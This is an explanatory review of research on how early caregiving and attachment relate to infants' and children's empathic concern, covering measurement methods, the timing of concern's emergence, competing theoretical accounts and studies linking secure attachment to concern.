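# Early caregiving, attachment and the development of concern for others

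## What are empathic concern and attachment, and how are they measured?

Empathic concern is feeling for someone in distress or need, with a focus on that person's welfare. Attachment is a child's lasting bond with a particular caregiver, whom the child turns to when frightened, hurt or tired. Psychologists have studied both for at least half a century, and one of the field's older ideas is that children come to care about others because someone has cared for them.

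A competing idea is that concern for others starts from having needs. Every infant gets hungry, cold and frightened and can do almost nothing about it alone. On this view, a being that can suffer already has most of what it takes to mind when another suffers. But not every infant has someone who reliably meets its needs, so the question is whether concern depends on having needs or on having them reliably met.

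Infants all need care to much the same degree, so this need cannot explain why one child comforts a crying playmate and another walks off. It could still be necessary for anyone to develop concern for others. The care children receive varies a great deal, so researchers can compare those who receive more with those who receive less. However, these children tend to differ in other ways too, including in the genes they share with the parents who look after them.

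### The parts of empathy

When a toddler in a playground sees another child fall and cry, she can have several inner reactions, which lead to different behaviour.

A child who sees another child upset may burst into tears herself. This is emotional contagion, in which she catches the other child's emotion without necessarily caring about him. *When do children begin to care for others?* (Paulus, Becher and colleagues, 2024) adds that a child in this state does not understand that her feeling comes from the other person. Even newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, and they cry more at this than at other equally loud, unpleasant sounds.

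A girl who sees a boy fall and cry may become upset herself and hide her face in her father's coat, or leave. This is personal distress, a self-focused, unpleasant reaction to another's suffering. She may know that the boy is the one who is hurt and still find his crying too upsetting to bear. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) hold in *Caring babies*, a study of Israeli infants, that whether a child feels concern or personal distress depends on whether she can keep her own arousal in check and so go on attending to the person who is hurt.

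If a girl looks from a boy's face to his scraped knee, or asks him why he is sad, she is showing cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels or thinks. Researchers also call this "hypothesis testing", and *Individual differences in empathy‐related responses in early childhood* gives a question like hers as an example. She could be asking only out of curiosity.

Affective empathy is the broad term for sharing or responding emotionally to what another person feels. It includes both emotional contagion, such as crying because another child is crying, and empathic concern, which is a feeling about the other person. A toddler who feels empathic concern for a boy in pain stops playing, looks serious and perhaps leans or walks towards him. She is worried about him but need not feel what he feels. Labels vary, which makes the literature harder to read. Speidel, Orlitsky and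 colleagues (2026), in *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, reserve "empathy" for experiencing the same emotion as another person and use "sympathy" for concern, while other authors treat sympathy and empathic concern as the same thing.

Finally, she may bring him her teddy, pat him or fetch an adult. This is prosocial behaviour, voluntary action meant to benefit another. She may do it out of concern or because an adult is watching. She may also feel concern but do nothing because she doesn't know how to help. Toddlers often show no visible response. Macmillan's *Prosocial Behavior*, a textbook page, cites a 1987 study by Howes and Farver in which children aged 16 to 33 months responded to another child's distress with looks of concern or attempts to console or help about 20% of the time.

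Helping alone does not show whether a child feels concern or personal distress, since comforting a crying boy also stops the noise that bothers her. *The influence of empathic concern on prosocial behavior in children* (Williams, O'Driscoll and Moore, 2014) recounts an experiment that separated the two by varying how easily undergraduates could leave. People high in empathic concern helped whether or not leaving was easy, while those who mainly wanted to relieve their own distress helped less when it was easy.

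### How researchers measure concern

Waiting in playgrounds for children to fall is slow, so researchers stage the accident. In the version that Davidov and colleagues used in families' homes, the experimenter sat down in front of the infant, pretended to hurt her knee and acted out pain for a minute, intensely for 30 seconds and then more quietly. She avoided eye contact so as not to invite a response. The mother did the same with a finger that she pretended to hit while playing with a pounding toy. The infants also watched a 50-second video of another baby crying. Coders then scored each recording on several scales from 0 to 3:

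- Concern: a sobered or sad face or a furrowed brow, with the eyes on the victim, and sometimes a sympathetic sound or a lean forward.
- Inquiry: looking back and forth between the victim's face and the "hurt" finger, sounds with a questioning tone and, at later ages, actual questions.
- Self-distress: 1 for fussing or a fearful face, 2 for whimpering, 3 for full crying.
- Prosocial behaviour: 1 for a quick pat or a toy handed over, up to 3 for a long effort to comfort or help.

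Coders working separately gave closely matching scores, though it is harder to tell whether they read the infants' expressions correctly. The coders could hear crying in the background, which might have influenced their scores, so the researchers also had a coder rate six-month-old infants without sound and without knowing what each infant was looking at. This coder still rated concern much higher during the distress scenes than during the neutral ones.

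Children of five or six can report on feelings directly. Williams and colleagues showed 50 of them a film about a girl called Jenny. In one version her dog runs away and she is visibly upset; in the other she prepares for a yard sale. Each child pointed to faces on a nine-point scale to rate how Jenny felt and how the film had made the child feel, then divided stickers between themselves and Jenny. Children who had seen the sad film chose the more generous split an average of 10.0 times out of 16, compared with 8.0 in the other group. The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two measures rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link, but it does not show which causes which. Generosity correlated with the rating of Jenny's feelings (*r* = 0.39) and hardly at all with the rating of the child's own (*r* = 0.08).

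Williams and colleagues conclude that empathic concern, more than personal distress, drove the sharing. The conclusion is plausible, but the measure is weak. A child who points to a sad face for Jenny has worked out that Jenny is sad, which is cognitive empathy by the definitions above. The correlation also pools children across the two films, and the films by themselves changed both the ratings and the sharing.

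Other researchers have tried to distinguish the two states using bodily signs. *Differentiation of Personal Distress and Sympathy in Children and Adults* (1988) reports that heart rate changes, facial expressions and self-reports differed between the two methods used to evoke emotion, and that these measures generally agreed with questionnaire scores for empathy.

Questionnaires are the cheapest tool and are very common for older children and adults. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in the early 1980s, has separate scales for empathic concern, personal distress and perspective-taking, so a person can score high on one and low on another. Its weakness is that people answer according to how they see themselves or want others to see them.

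Some studies measure a lack of concern by looking at callous-unemotional traits, which include low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others. A parent, a teacher or the young person usually rates these traits by questionnaire. A high score suggests that concern is missing, but the measure is rough because it mixes concern with guilt and the outward show of emotion. A child who keeps a blank face, or who has learned to stay out of the way when people cry, can look callous to a teacher. This is a particular worry with children who grew up without steady care. A low score from a parent or teacher means only that they have not noticed any coldness in the child.

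### When concern first appears

Psychologists long accepted that concern for others begins in the second year of life. Martin Hoffman, whose stage theory dominated the field, held that infants under one cannot tell another's distress from their own, so they can only become distressed themselves. In his theory, concern requires an explicit sense of self. Psychologists test for this by putting a red dot on a child's nose and placing the child in front of a mirror. A child who touches their own nose has recognised the reflection, and children begin to do this towards the middle of the second year.

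Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues gave this view influential support in 1992. They combined the mirror test with reports from home on how children reacted to staged distress, and watched children respond to a stranger's pretended pain at 18, 21 and 24 months. According to Paulus and colleagues, self-recognition was associated with showing concern and trying to help. A 1990 review by Zahn-Waxler and Radke-Yarrow, *The origins of empathic concern*, reported that children as young as two can interpret another person's state in simple ways, feel it and try to relieve it.

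Few researchers had looked for concern much earlier, but Zahn-Waxler had. She, Ronit Roth-Hanania and Maayan Davidov followed 37 infants and reported in *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011) that they showed modest concern before their first birthday but still rarely helped. Two years later, in *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life*, Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues argued that concern does not depend on self-reflection. They held that an infant needs only an implicit sense that the crying comes from someone else, and there is evidence of this sense even in newborns.

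*Caring babies* was a larger test of this claim, in which Davidov and colleagues saw 165 infants at three months and most of them again at 6, 12 and 18 months. For neutral comparison scenes, the infants watched their mothers read aloud from a school science textbook and saw a video of a babbling baby. At three months the average concern score was 0.64 when someone was in distress and 0.25 in the neutral scenes. At six months it was 1.02 against 0.27. Self-distress was no higher when someone was in distress than in the neutral scenes, which counts against the idea that young infants merely become distressed by others' crying. Concern then grew slowly, to 1.29 at 18 months. Helping began later and increased faster, from no infants at six months to 14% at 12 months and 41% at 18 months. Infants who showed more empathy at three to six months were more likely to try to help at 18 months.

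A score of 0.64 still corresponds to a slight change of expression. Most of the three-month-olds (69%) also smiled during at least one distress scene, some apparently from confusion and others as if to start a friendlier exchange.

Paulus and colleagues doubt that such looks are concern, because a furrowed brow can express surprise and a sad face can be emotional contagion. Comparing a mother's pretend injury with her calmly reading a textbook also could not show whether infants were responding to suffering or to any sudden strong emotion. The team therefore staged the pretend injury for 127 infants between 6 and 18 months, added an adult who laughed for a minute, and used Davidov's coding scheme. At six months, infants showed more concern for the crying adult than for the laughing one, but both scores were low (0.32 and 0.15), and infants with higher concern scores also tended to have higher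 self-distress scores (*r* = 0.42 with the experimenter). The gap widened only after ten months. Concern for the crying adult rose by about half a point by 14 months and by another 0.28 by 18 months, while concern for the laughing adult did not rise. At 18 months, but not earlier, children who showed more concern for their mothers also tended to show more for the experimenter.

Part of this dispute is about where to set the threshold for concern. Six-month-olds averaged 1.13 towards the crying experimenter in Davidov's study and 0.32 in Paulus's, on nominally the same scale. So the coders, the actors or the infants differed between the two laboratories by more than the effect in question.

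Comforting is stronger evidence of empathic concern than a concerned face, which may reflect emotional contagion, as Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Early empathy development*. They tested 44 infants in rural Uganda and 49 in and around York, England, at 9 and 18 months. Infants saw their mother get hurt and, for comparison, saw an adult who had the same accident and was just as unresponsive but showed no pain. At nine months, six Ugandan and four British infants comforted their hurt mothers, for instance with a pat or a stroke, while only one infant comforted the adult who showed no pain. Comforting was more common at 18 months, but a concerned face at nine months did not predict it.

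In September 2026, Speidel and colleagues still treated the timing of concern's emergence as unsettled. There is good evidence that infants respond to others' distress with more than fright before their first birthday, and that they show concern in the full sense by 14 to 18 months. We can conclude only a limited amount from these early dates about the role of need and care. Concern that appears at three months cannot depend on years of affectionate upbringing, but by then someone has already fed, held and soothed the infant hundreds of times. Every infant in these studies also had a mother who could take part by acting distressed.

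### Attachment and the Strange Situation

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who worked with him, developed the modern idea of attachment. Bowlby argued that evolution had given infants a system of behaviour that keeps them close to a protecting adult, above all when they are distressed or alarmed. An attached infant wants a particular person, not just anyone who can provide food and warmth, and protests when that person leaves. Bowlby also thought that children form an internal working model from these bonds, a set of expectations about whether others will help them and whether they deserve help.

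Ainsworth and Barbara Wittig devised the standard test in the late 1960s. They called it the Strange Situation, and Simply Psychology's *Mary Ainsworth* gives its length as roughly 20 minutes. It is for children of about one to two years. A teaching video, *The Strange Situation*, sets out eight stages of about three minutes each:

1. The mother and the baby are together in an unfamiliar room.
2. A stranger joins them.
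3. The mother leaves, and the baby stays with the stranger.
4. The mother returns.
5. The stranger leaves.
6. The mother leaves too, and the baby is alone.
7. The stranger returns.
8. The mother returns and the stranger leaves.

Observers record how the baby explores the room and score four behaviors toward the mother: seeking closeness and contact, holding on to contact, avoiding it, and resisting contact and comfort. They give the most weight to the reunions, when the mother returns. Crying when she leaves is a poor guide to security, because many securely attached babies cry hard.

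A baby with a secure attachment seeks comfort from the mother when she returns, soon calms down and goes back to playing. Most children show this pattern. A baby with an avoidant attachment shows little upset when she leaves and looks away or plays on when she returns. Macmillan's *Attachment Behaviors in the Strange Situation* describes a resistant infant as one who clings to the mother instead of exploring, gets very upset when she leaves and clearly wants contact when she returns. This infant often pushes her away angrily when she picks the infant up. Avoidant and resistant babies are still attached to their mothers, and some theorists see both patterns as reasonable adjustments to the care these babies get.

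Mary Main and Judith Solomon added the disorganized pattern in 1990, for babies who seem to have no consistent way of coping with the situation. Some run and hide when they see the caregiver. Others avoid her at one reunion, then cling and resist at the next. The encyclopedia article *Strange situation* reports criticism that this category may group together behaviours that have little in common.

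An attachment pattern describes a child's relationship with a particular caregiver, so a child can be secure with one parent and avoidant with the other. The attachment test measures how a child responds to her own distress, while the pretend injury measures how she responds to someone else's. Researchers therefore have to establish whether the two responses are linked.

Ainsworth attributed the differences between babies to caregiver sensitivity, which means noticing a child's signals, reading them correctly and responding promptly and appropriately. When a toddler falls, a sensitive father checks whether she is hurt or only startled, and picks her up or lets her carry on accordingly. A father who picks her up every time is attentive but isn't reading her signals. To measure sensitivity, researchers usually film a parent and child together and have trained coders rate the parent. Paulus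 and colleagues filmed eight minutes of free play with standard toys on a picnic blanket and rated the mothers on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.4. Few babies are distressed during eight minutes of play with new toys, so this kind of rating may miss how a mother responds to crying. For that reason, Orlitsky, Davidov and colleagues, in *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?*, score a mother's response to her infant's distress separately from her response to other signals and from the affection she shows.

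## How could being cared for make a child care about others?

A girl has fallen over many times, and her father has picked her up each time. One day she sees a boy fall and cry. If her father's help makes her more likely to care about the boy, it must have changed something in her that lasts when her father is out of sight. She may feel safe enough to think about someone else, have learned what people do when others get hurt, or be able to stay calm around crying. She may be copying her father. The way he handled her may also have shaped how her body and brain respond to people.

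All of these explanations could be true together, since one hug can reassure, teach and calm a child at once. That makes them hard to test separately, but each implies that a child lacks something different when nobody picks her up.

### Feeling safe enough to attend to someone else

Bowlby thought people inherit a caregiving system as well as the attachment system that sends a frightened child to a protector. Another person's distress sets off the caregiving system, which shuts down when that person seems safe again. Bowlby assumed caregiving evolved because it helped people's children and other relatives survive, though its immediate aim is the other person's welfare.

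Each person has both an attachment system and a caregiving system, and the two compete. Gillath, Shaver and Mikulincer (2005), in *An attachment-theoretical approach to compassion and altruism*, start from Bowlby's point that a threat to oneself is urgent and so suppresses other activity. Ainsworth saw this in the Strange Situation, where babies explored less once their mothers had left. Gillath and colleagues argue that alarm suppresses caregiving in the same way, so a frightened person seeks help before attending to other people's needs.

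The girl's father has come reliably, so she expects help and her own alarm passes quickly. The boy's crying may startle her, but she soon has attention to spare for him, and her caregiving system can respond. A girl whose father came only sometimes would still be dealing with her own alarm. *Attachment security, compassion, and altruism*, a short 2005 article, describes insecurity as a failure of the attachment system to reach its goal, a failure that inhibits the caregiving system.

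Much of the detailed work on this idea is with adults, whom researchers often score by questionnaire on two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is worry that others will not be there in times of need. Attachment avoidance is distrust of others and a wish to keep them at a distance. A secure adult scores low on both. Gillath and colleagues expect anxious people to take in another's suffering and then become preoccupied with their own worries. They suggest that seeing someone in distress can make an avoidant person see his own weakness, so he pulls away and may feel superior or even contemptuous.

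*A Lifespan Perspective on Attachment and Care for Others* (Shaver, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2016) describes two laboratory experiments in which one member of a dating couple had to prepare and give a videotaped speech. The researchers told the other member that the partner was either extremely nervous or not nervous at all, and let them write the partner a private note. People with more avoidant attachment wrote less supportive notes in both cases, and they gave less practical help when the partner was nervous than when the partner was calm. People with more anxious attachment reported a good deal of empathy and kept thinking about the partner, but their notes were no more supportive when the partner was nervous.

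The anxious group doesn't fit well with the idea that insecurity uses up attention. They paid attention to their partner but still did not give better help. *Attachment, caregiving in couple relationships, and prosocial behavior in the wider world* (Shaver, Mikulincer and Cassidy, 2018) accordingly distinguishes avoidant people, who have less wish to help, from anxious people, who have trouble managing their own feelings.

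Some findings go against the idea that insecurely attached people help less because their own worries take up their attention. In one experiment, participants believed they had accidentally set off a computer virus that wiped an experimenter's machine. On the way to warn the technicians, they had four chances to stop and do something else. The more anxious participants were less willing to be delayed, although alarm should have turned them towards their own worries. In another experiment, highly avoidant people helped as much as anyone else once they believed that helping would neither bring them closer to the other person nor affect their own emotions, so it is hard to argue that they had no attention to spare.

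The first step of the argument has more direct support. In *A Behavioral Systems Perspective on Compassionate Love*, Mikulincer (2008) recounts that his group showed young adults threatening words such as "failure" or "separation" too briefly for them to notice, and their minds turned automatically to their caregivers. It is more doubtful that this leads people to neglect others. Shaver and Mikulincer have tested this second step by reminding adults of a loving person and measuring whether their compassion grows.

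On this account, the child already has a caregiving system, and security only removes the fear that inhibits it. A neglected child should therefore show concern for others whenever she feels safe. If she still showed none, something besides fear would have to explain it.

### Learning both sides of a caring relationship

The girl may instead have learned how such scenes go. Cassidy, Jones and Shaver (2013), in *Contributions of attachment theory and research*, describe the simple scripts from which researchers think children build their internal working models, such as "When I am hurt, I go to my mother and receive comfort." The psychologists Sroufe and Fleeson proposed in 1986 that a child who receives good care learns both the hurt child's part and the helper's, and can take the helper's part when someone else gets hurt.

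There is reasonable evidence that secure children know the script. Harriet Waters and colleagues asked three- and four-year-olds to finish stories, such as one that begins with a child hurting his knee while rock-climbing with his parents. Children who had been more secure at two told more stories in which someone turned to another person and got help.

Susan Johnson and colleagues looked for the same expectations in infants, using a large oval as the "caregiver" and a small oval as the "child". Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. When the ovals separated and the small one seemed distressed, securely attached infants looked longer if the large oval did not respond, while insecurely attached infants looked longer if it did. The infants apparently expected the large oval to treat the small one as their own mothers treated them.

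A child can know that people help those in need without helping anyone herself. If she has only ever received comfort, she could as easily conclude that others will comfort her as that she should comfort them. Shaver and colleagues concede that how a model of others as caring becomes a model of oneself as caring "remains unclear". They mention that children may simply pick up the routine of caring, as they learn to eat with a spoon, in which case the working model would explain little of how they come to care for others.

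The claim that infants learn what to expect from their caregivers is also partly an assumption. Cassidy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no experiment had shown infants using how a person has treated them to predict how that person will treat them. Care is never perfectly reliable, so an infant must also judge probabilities, such as how likely someone is to come if she cries. Other research suggests that by 18 months infants reason about probabilities in areas such as objects and language, but Cassidy and colleagues found no such work on infants and their caregivers.

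Children may also learn from the same scenes when distress is appropriate. In an experiment that Shaver and colleagues cite, three-year-olds showed more empathy and willingness to help when an adult's distress seemed appropriate to the harm. They suspect that children learn what counts as appropriate from how adults responded to the children's own distress. A child whose parents dismissed every scraped knee might walk past the boy because she thinks a scraped knee is no reason to cry.

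The working-model account would be doubtful if children who expect no comfort readily comforted others, or if children's expectations had no bearing on their behavior.

### Staying calm near someone else's distress

A crying child is unpleasant to be near. According to *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents*, an onlooker's first shared feeling probably often turns into sympathy, personal distress or each in turn. Nancy Eisenberg, a psychologist who has studied children's sympathy for decades, and her colleagues have argued that sympathy requires moderate arousal that the child does not find too unpleasant. Davidov and colleagues made a similar point about infants.

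On this account, being soothed teaches a child to keep her arousal moderate. A young infant can do little to calm herself, so an adult lifts her, rocks her and talks to her until she stops crying. Developmental psychologists call this coregulation. After many repetitions, the child can do some of the calming alone. When another child cries, she is upset but not overwhelmed, so she keeps looking at him and feels concern. A child without this practice is more likely to cry too, or to leave.

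Some evidence links secure attachment to better regulation of arousal, and better regulation to concern for others. Cassidy and colleagues cite a study in which timid toddlers with insecure attachments had raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol after they met something unfamiliar. Shaver and colleagues cite work by Taylor, Eisenberg and Spinrad, who measured how much children's heart rate varied with their breathing. Psychologists take this variation as a sign of how well a person can regulate arousal. At three and a half, children with more of it were rated as more sympathetic by their mothers. The path from this early measure, through self-control at four, to sympathy at six and seven was only marginally significant. Few studies have followed children from attachment through regulation to concern.

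The direction of cause is also uncertain. Some babies are fearful from the start, and Shaver and colleagues acknowledge that such babies may draw less sensitive care from their parents and also be more prone to personal distress. Temperament would then explain both why they are poorly soothed and why they show little concern for others.

Children who look after a depressed parent are harder to explain. Some studies found the most frequent empathic behaviour among children of severely depressed mothers, or of single mothers who relied on their children for comfort. These children have probably had less soothing than most, so on the regulation account they should withdraw. Shaver and colleagues suggest that some of them are "compulsive caregivers", who look after others out of personal distress or to keep someone close. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any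 caring behaviour by an insecure child. One way to check is to make leaving easy, as researchers do to separate concern from distress in adults. A child who helps only to end her own discomfort should then leave.

Being calm is not enough to make a child care about others, because a child who is unmoved by crying may calmly go on building her tower. Emotional regulation explains how a child who already cares about a crying boy can bear to keep looking at him, but not why she cares.

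### Following an example, and wanting to

Older theories of upbringing emphasize parents' teaching, in which parents explain, praise, punish and set an example, and children adopt what they see. Shaver and colleagues report considerable evidence that reasoning, gentle discipline, talk about feelings and examples of kindness promote empathy and helping. If teaching were the only influence, the father would matter as someone to imitate, and it would make little difference whether he picked up his daughter or another child.

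Ainsworth, Silvia Bell and Donelda Stayton argued in 1974 that children need much less pushing than this. They thought infants are naturally ready to respond to other people and become cooperative when their mothers respond to them. In their words, "socialization results from reciprocal mother–infant responsiveness". Shaver and colleagues extend this idea to concern for others, which on this view may need no explicit teaching.

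Grazyna Kochanska, who studies the development of conscience, combined the two ideas. She uses the term "mutually responsive orientation" for a relationship in which parent and child each readily answer the other's signals. In her account, a child whose parent is responsive comes to cooperate gladly, and so takes the parent's values and example to heart. The same kindness from a parent the child distrusts would have less effect. Kochanska and colleagues reported in 2004 that positive parenting was linked to a stronger conscience only among securely attached children. That supports her account, though conscience also includes feeling guilt and keeping rules when no one is watching, and a child can do both without much feeling for others.

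A later study by Kim and Kochanska measured something closer to concern. In their review, *Attachment and the Development of Prosocial Behavior in Children and Adolescents*, Martins, Santos and colleagues (2022) report that children in the study who were both insecure and low in empathy were particularly unhelpful. Security seems to have mattered most for children with little empathy. It may have made them willing to help even when they did not feel much, as Kochanska's account would lead us to expect. That would make security a cause of helping more than of concern.

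Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues argued in 1979 that a child must receive a parent's kindness as well as see it. Families usually provide both together, so it is hard to tell which matters. A father who is tender with his daughter and indifferent to everyone else would help separate the two. If she learns by copying, she should be indifferent to strangers too. If his tenderness works by making her feel safe, she should show concern for them.

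Nobody has settled how the transmission works. Stern (2016), in *Empathy in Parents and Children*, a thesis on 89 preschoolers and their mothers, wrote that it "remains poorly understood". Shaver and colleagues allow that sensitive parents may foster security and concern separately, with neither causing the other, or pass on both through their genes. Empathy can also strengthen attachment. *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* gives the example of friends whose bond grows stronger because they understand each other's feelings. Kochanska's account allows for this, because in it parent and child respond to each other.

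### Having one's body kept in balance by someone else

In all the explanations so far, care gives the child expectations, skills or examples. Some researchers think that care has an earlier effect, on the infant's body.

Part of the inspiration comes from the psychobiologist Myron Hofer's work with rats. In the 1970s he noticed that pups cry out when they lose their mother, and he asked what could cause this in an animal without a human's mental picture of her. He and his colleagues found that separation changed the pups' heart rate, body temperature, feeding and exploration. By supplying parts of a mother's care separately, such as food, warmth or licking, they could work out which part governed which function. Hofer called these parts hidden regulators. Through them, the mother controlled several of the pup's bodily systems without the pup having to think about her.

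Human infants depend on others in much the same way. Cassidy and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruth Feldman and colleagues that used the still-face procedure, in which a mother briefly stops responding emotionally to her infant. The mother's touch reduced the infant's cortisol response to this stress. Feldman's wider work is on synchrony, the moment-by-moment matching of gaze, voice, touch and arousal between parent and infant. A 2025 review, *Rethinking empathy development in childhood and adolescence*, links synchrony to empathy: when a caregiver mirrors an infant's signals and answers them appropriately, the infant learns about emotions, which prepares her to understand other people's.

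A hungry newborn has an unpleasant feeling and can do nothing about its cause, so someone else must work out what is wrong and put it right. In *Mentalizing homeostasis* (2017), Aikaterini Fotopoulou and Manos Tsakiris propose that infants come to make sense of their inner bodily feelings through this kind of contact, so that even the basic feeling of being a self has a social origin.

In *Growing a social brain*, Shir Atzil, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2018) make the related claim that infants learn to be interested in people, and they doubt that this requires a ready-made social brain. The brain's first job is to keep the body supplied and in balance, a process called allostasis, and a human infant can do this only with a caregiver's help. Faces, voices and touch are repeatedly present when hunger ends and warmth returns, so the infant learns that people matter, and this learning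 shapes how her brain develops.

A baby needs both discomfort and care to learn about other people. If she never got hungry or cold, a caregiver's arrival would teach her little, and if nobody responded to her hunger, she would learn about hunger but not about people. This also explains how care could already matter at three months, when Davidov and colleagues saw the first signs of concern.

Atzil and colleagues explain social interest, but their account also leaves a gap between that interest and empathic concern. An infant who has learned that people bring milk has a good reason to watch them and want them near. This doesn't explain why the infant would mind what happens to them, since a purely selfish creature would also watch whoever feeds it. Explaining concern requires one of the other mechanisms or a further argument. Infants who received food and warmth on a fixed schedule, with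 little response to their signals, would provide a test of the account. If they became as interested in people and as attuned to feelings as other infants, responsive care would not be how infants learn these things.

### Could having needs be enough?

According to a rival view, having needs of her own is enough for a child to come to care about others. She knows that pain is bad from the first time she feels it, which no parent can teach her, and she needs this knowledge to see what is wrong when a boy cries. If she can recognise that he is in the same state, she has a reason to want it to stop. Care may have kept her alive, but on this view it adds nothing to her understanding of suffering.

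Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal argued in 2002 that when we attend to another's state, our brains automatically activate our own representations of that state. This is a plausible mechanism for recognizing another's needs. They did not claim that having needs is enough to produce concern for others, but their idea could support that view. The signs of concern at three to six months also support it, since they appear before a child can have learned much by instruction or example.

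But sharing a vulnerability with someone does not determine how a person responds to their suffering. Gillath and colleagues describe avoidant adults who see their own weakness in a sufferer and back away because of it. In 1985, Mary Main and Carol George observed toddlers in day care. Although the abused toddlers knew what it was like to be hurt, they never responded to another child's distress with concern, according to Shaver and colleagues, and often reacted with physical attacks, fear or anger.

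A defender can reply that abuse differs from a lack of care. An abusive parent also causes fear and sets an example of cruelty, and these might damage a concern that the child's needs had produced on their own. This is a good reply, so the crucial case is a child who has had ordinary needs, enough food and no abuse, but nobody who stayed to look after her.

### Could evolution have done most of the work?

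The other rival view is that people care about those in distress because their ancestors had to care for infants. In *The origins of altruism in offspring care* (2013), Preston argues that mammals that approached and protected their helpless young left more descendants, and that humans use the same brain systems when they help strangers. The urge to help should therefore be strongest when the victim, like an infant, is vulnerable, in distress and in immediate need of help that the onlooker knows how to give.

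The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy added a reason why humans in particular are so attentive to one another. In *Mothers and Others* (2009) she argued that human mothers could not raise their slow-growing children alone and relied on fathers, grandmothers, older children and others. In her account, an infant in such a group had to attract and keep the interest of several people, and those who were good at reading others' moods and intentions got more care and survived more often. Over many generations this favoured people with a strong interest in what others feel.

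If this is right, upbringing adjusts a response that children already have. It might make a child quicker or slower to show concern, or teach her whom to show it to. Attachment theory shares part of this view, because Bowlby also thought the caregiving system evolved. He and Preston could agree that the girl inherited the urge to help the boy, and disagree only about how much her father had to do before she could show it.

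An evolved capacity can still depend on experience. Children inherit the ability to learn a language, but a child who hears no language will not speak one. Hrdy herself thought upbringing mattered a great deal, and worried that empathy might fail to develop in children who grow up without responsive care. So the disagreement is about what happens when care is missing. If upbringing only adjusts concern for others, children should still have some of it after a very poor start. A child who still showed no concern after years of good later care would be strong evidence against the view that upbringing only adjusts it.

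### What each account predicts for a child with no steady caregiver

Suppose a child has normal needs, and rotating staff feed her, wash her and keep her warm, but no one person regularly comforts her. The accounts make different predictions about how she will react to a crying child.

A child who walks past someone in need of help might be frightened, overwhelmed, uninterested or unsure what to do. Counting how often she helps would not separate these possibilities. Researchers would also need to see where she looks, whether she is calm, and what changes when she is with someone she trusts.

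| Account | Expected reaction to a crying child | Finding that would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Security frees attention | Little concern while she fears for herself, and more when she feels safe | She remains unconcerned even when she clearly feels safe |
| Internal working models | She expects no one to help and does not take the helper's part, even when calm | She comforts others readily while expecting no comfort herself |
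| Emotion regulation | The crying overwhelms her, so she cries too or moves away | She is hard to soothe herself but stays with the other child and shows concern |
| Modelling and mutual responsiveness | She rarely comforts others, unless she has seen someone do it whom she wants to copy | She comforts others as much as children who have had warm examples to follow |
| Bodily regulation by others | She takes less interest in people and finds feelings harder to read, her own included | Her interest in people and grasp of feelings are ordinary despite unresponsive care |
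| Needs are enough | She shows as much concern as other children | She shows much less concern, although she has had enough food and no abuse |
| Evolved parental care | She shows some concern, most of all for the small and helpless, but perhaps less readily | She shows none at all, even after years of good care |

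## Do securely attached children show more concern?

If children come to care about others because someone has cared for them, securely attached children should show more concern than insecurely attached ones. Researchers have been testing this prediction in ordinary families since the late 1970s. On average they find a small link in the expected direction, but its cause is hard to determine.

A good test would measure children's attachment first and their concern for others later. Observers would judge how the children responded to someone in distress, so that the results did not depend on reports from the children or their mothers. The researchers would also measure concern at the first assessment, because children who show more concern later may already have shown more then. Most studies meet only one or two of these conditions.

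### Toddlers and preschoolers

Some of the oldest evidence comes from Sroufe and his colleagues. According to Stern's thesis, they reported in 1979 that observers rated three-and-a-half-year-olds as more sympathetic to other children's distress if they had been securely attached as infants. In 1983 Sroufe reported that teachers rated secure preschoolers highest for empathy and avoidant preschoolers lowest.

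In 1989, Kestenbaum, Farber and Sroufe observed four-year-olds with other children in an everyday setting, years after their attachment had been measured and without staging an accident. Children who had been secure as infants showed more empathy for their peers than those who had been avoidant, but did not differ significantly from those who had been resistant. Most samples include few resistant infants, so a small study can easily miss a real difference. Alternatively, lower concern may go mainly with avoidance, because resistant children get upset easily but keep turning to people, while avoidant children have learned to look away.

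Other studies of attachment patterns disagree. In their review of prosocial behaviour, Martins and colleagues describe one by Eceiza and colleagues, in which secure and resistant children were both more prosocial than avoidant children, and one by Bureau and Moss, in which the patterns did not differ.

A child's concern may depend as much on who is in distress as on her attachment pattern. In *Development of Empathy in Girls during the Second Year of Life*, van der Mark, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg (2002) followed 125 first-born girls from 16 to 22 months. The girls saw their mothers and a stranger pretend to be in distress. As they grew older, their concern for their mothers rose, while their concern for the stranger fell. Less secure girls and girls with a fearful temperament showed less concern for the stranger.

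These findings fit the idea that security frees a child's attention for other people. A groaning stranger may frighten a toddler, so her own alarm is more likely to get in the way of concern for a stranger than for someone she knows. A wary child may also feel concern that coders miss because she backs away. However, van der Mark and colleagues found only weak links between the girls' concern and the parenting they received. This fits attachment theory less well, because if sensitive care produces security and security produces concern, sensitive care should also predict concern, at least modestly.

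Iannotti and colleagues reported in 1992 that toddlers' attachment predicted how prosocial they seemed to observers at age five, including in how they comforted others. It did not predict whether the children matched or understood other people's feelings. Stern tested 89 preschoolers and found more empathy among the securely attached ones, but after reviewing the earlier studies she concluded that there was "modest evidence at best" at this age.

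### Does staying calm explain the link?

Soothing may teach a child to stay calm near someone else's distress, and Panfile and Laible (2012) tested a version of this idea. They treated emotion regulation as a mediator, a step through which attachment could affect empathy. Martins, Santos and colleagues (2021) report in *Attachment and the Development of Moral Emotions in Children and Adolescents* that the more secure children in that study were rated higher on emotion regulation and, in turn, on empathy.

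The ratings are consistent with security improving regulation, which in turn increases empathy, but also with temperament influencing all three. A mediation analysis relies on correlations, and the researcher chooses the order of the steps. Martins and colleagues also found only ten studies from the past 30 years that met their criteria, and only four of those followed children over time.

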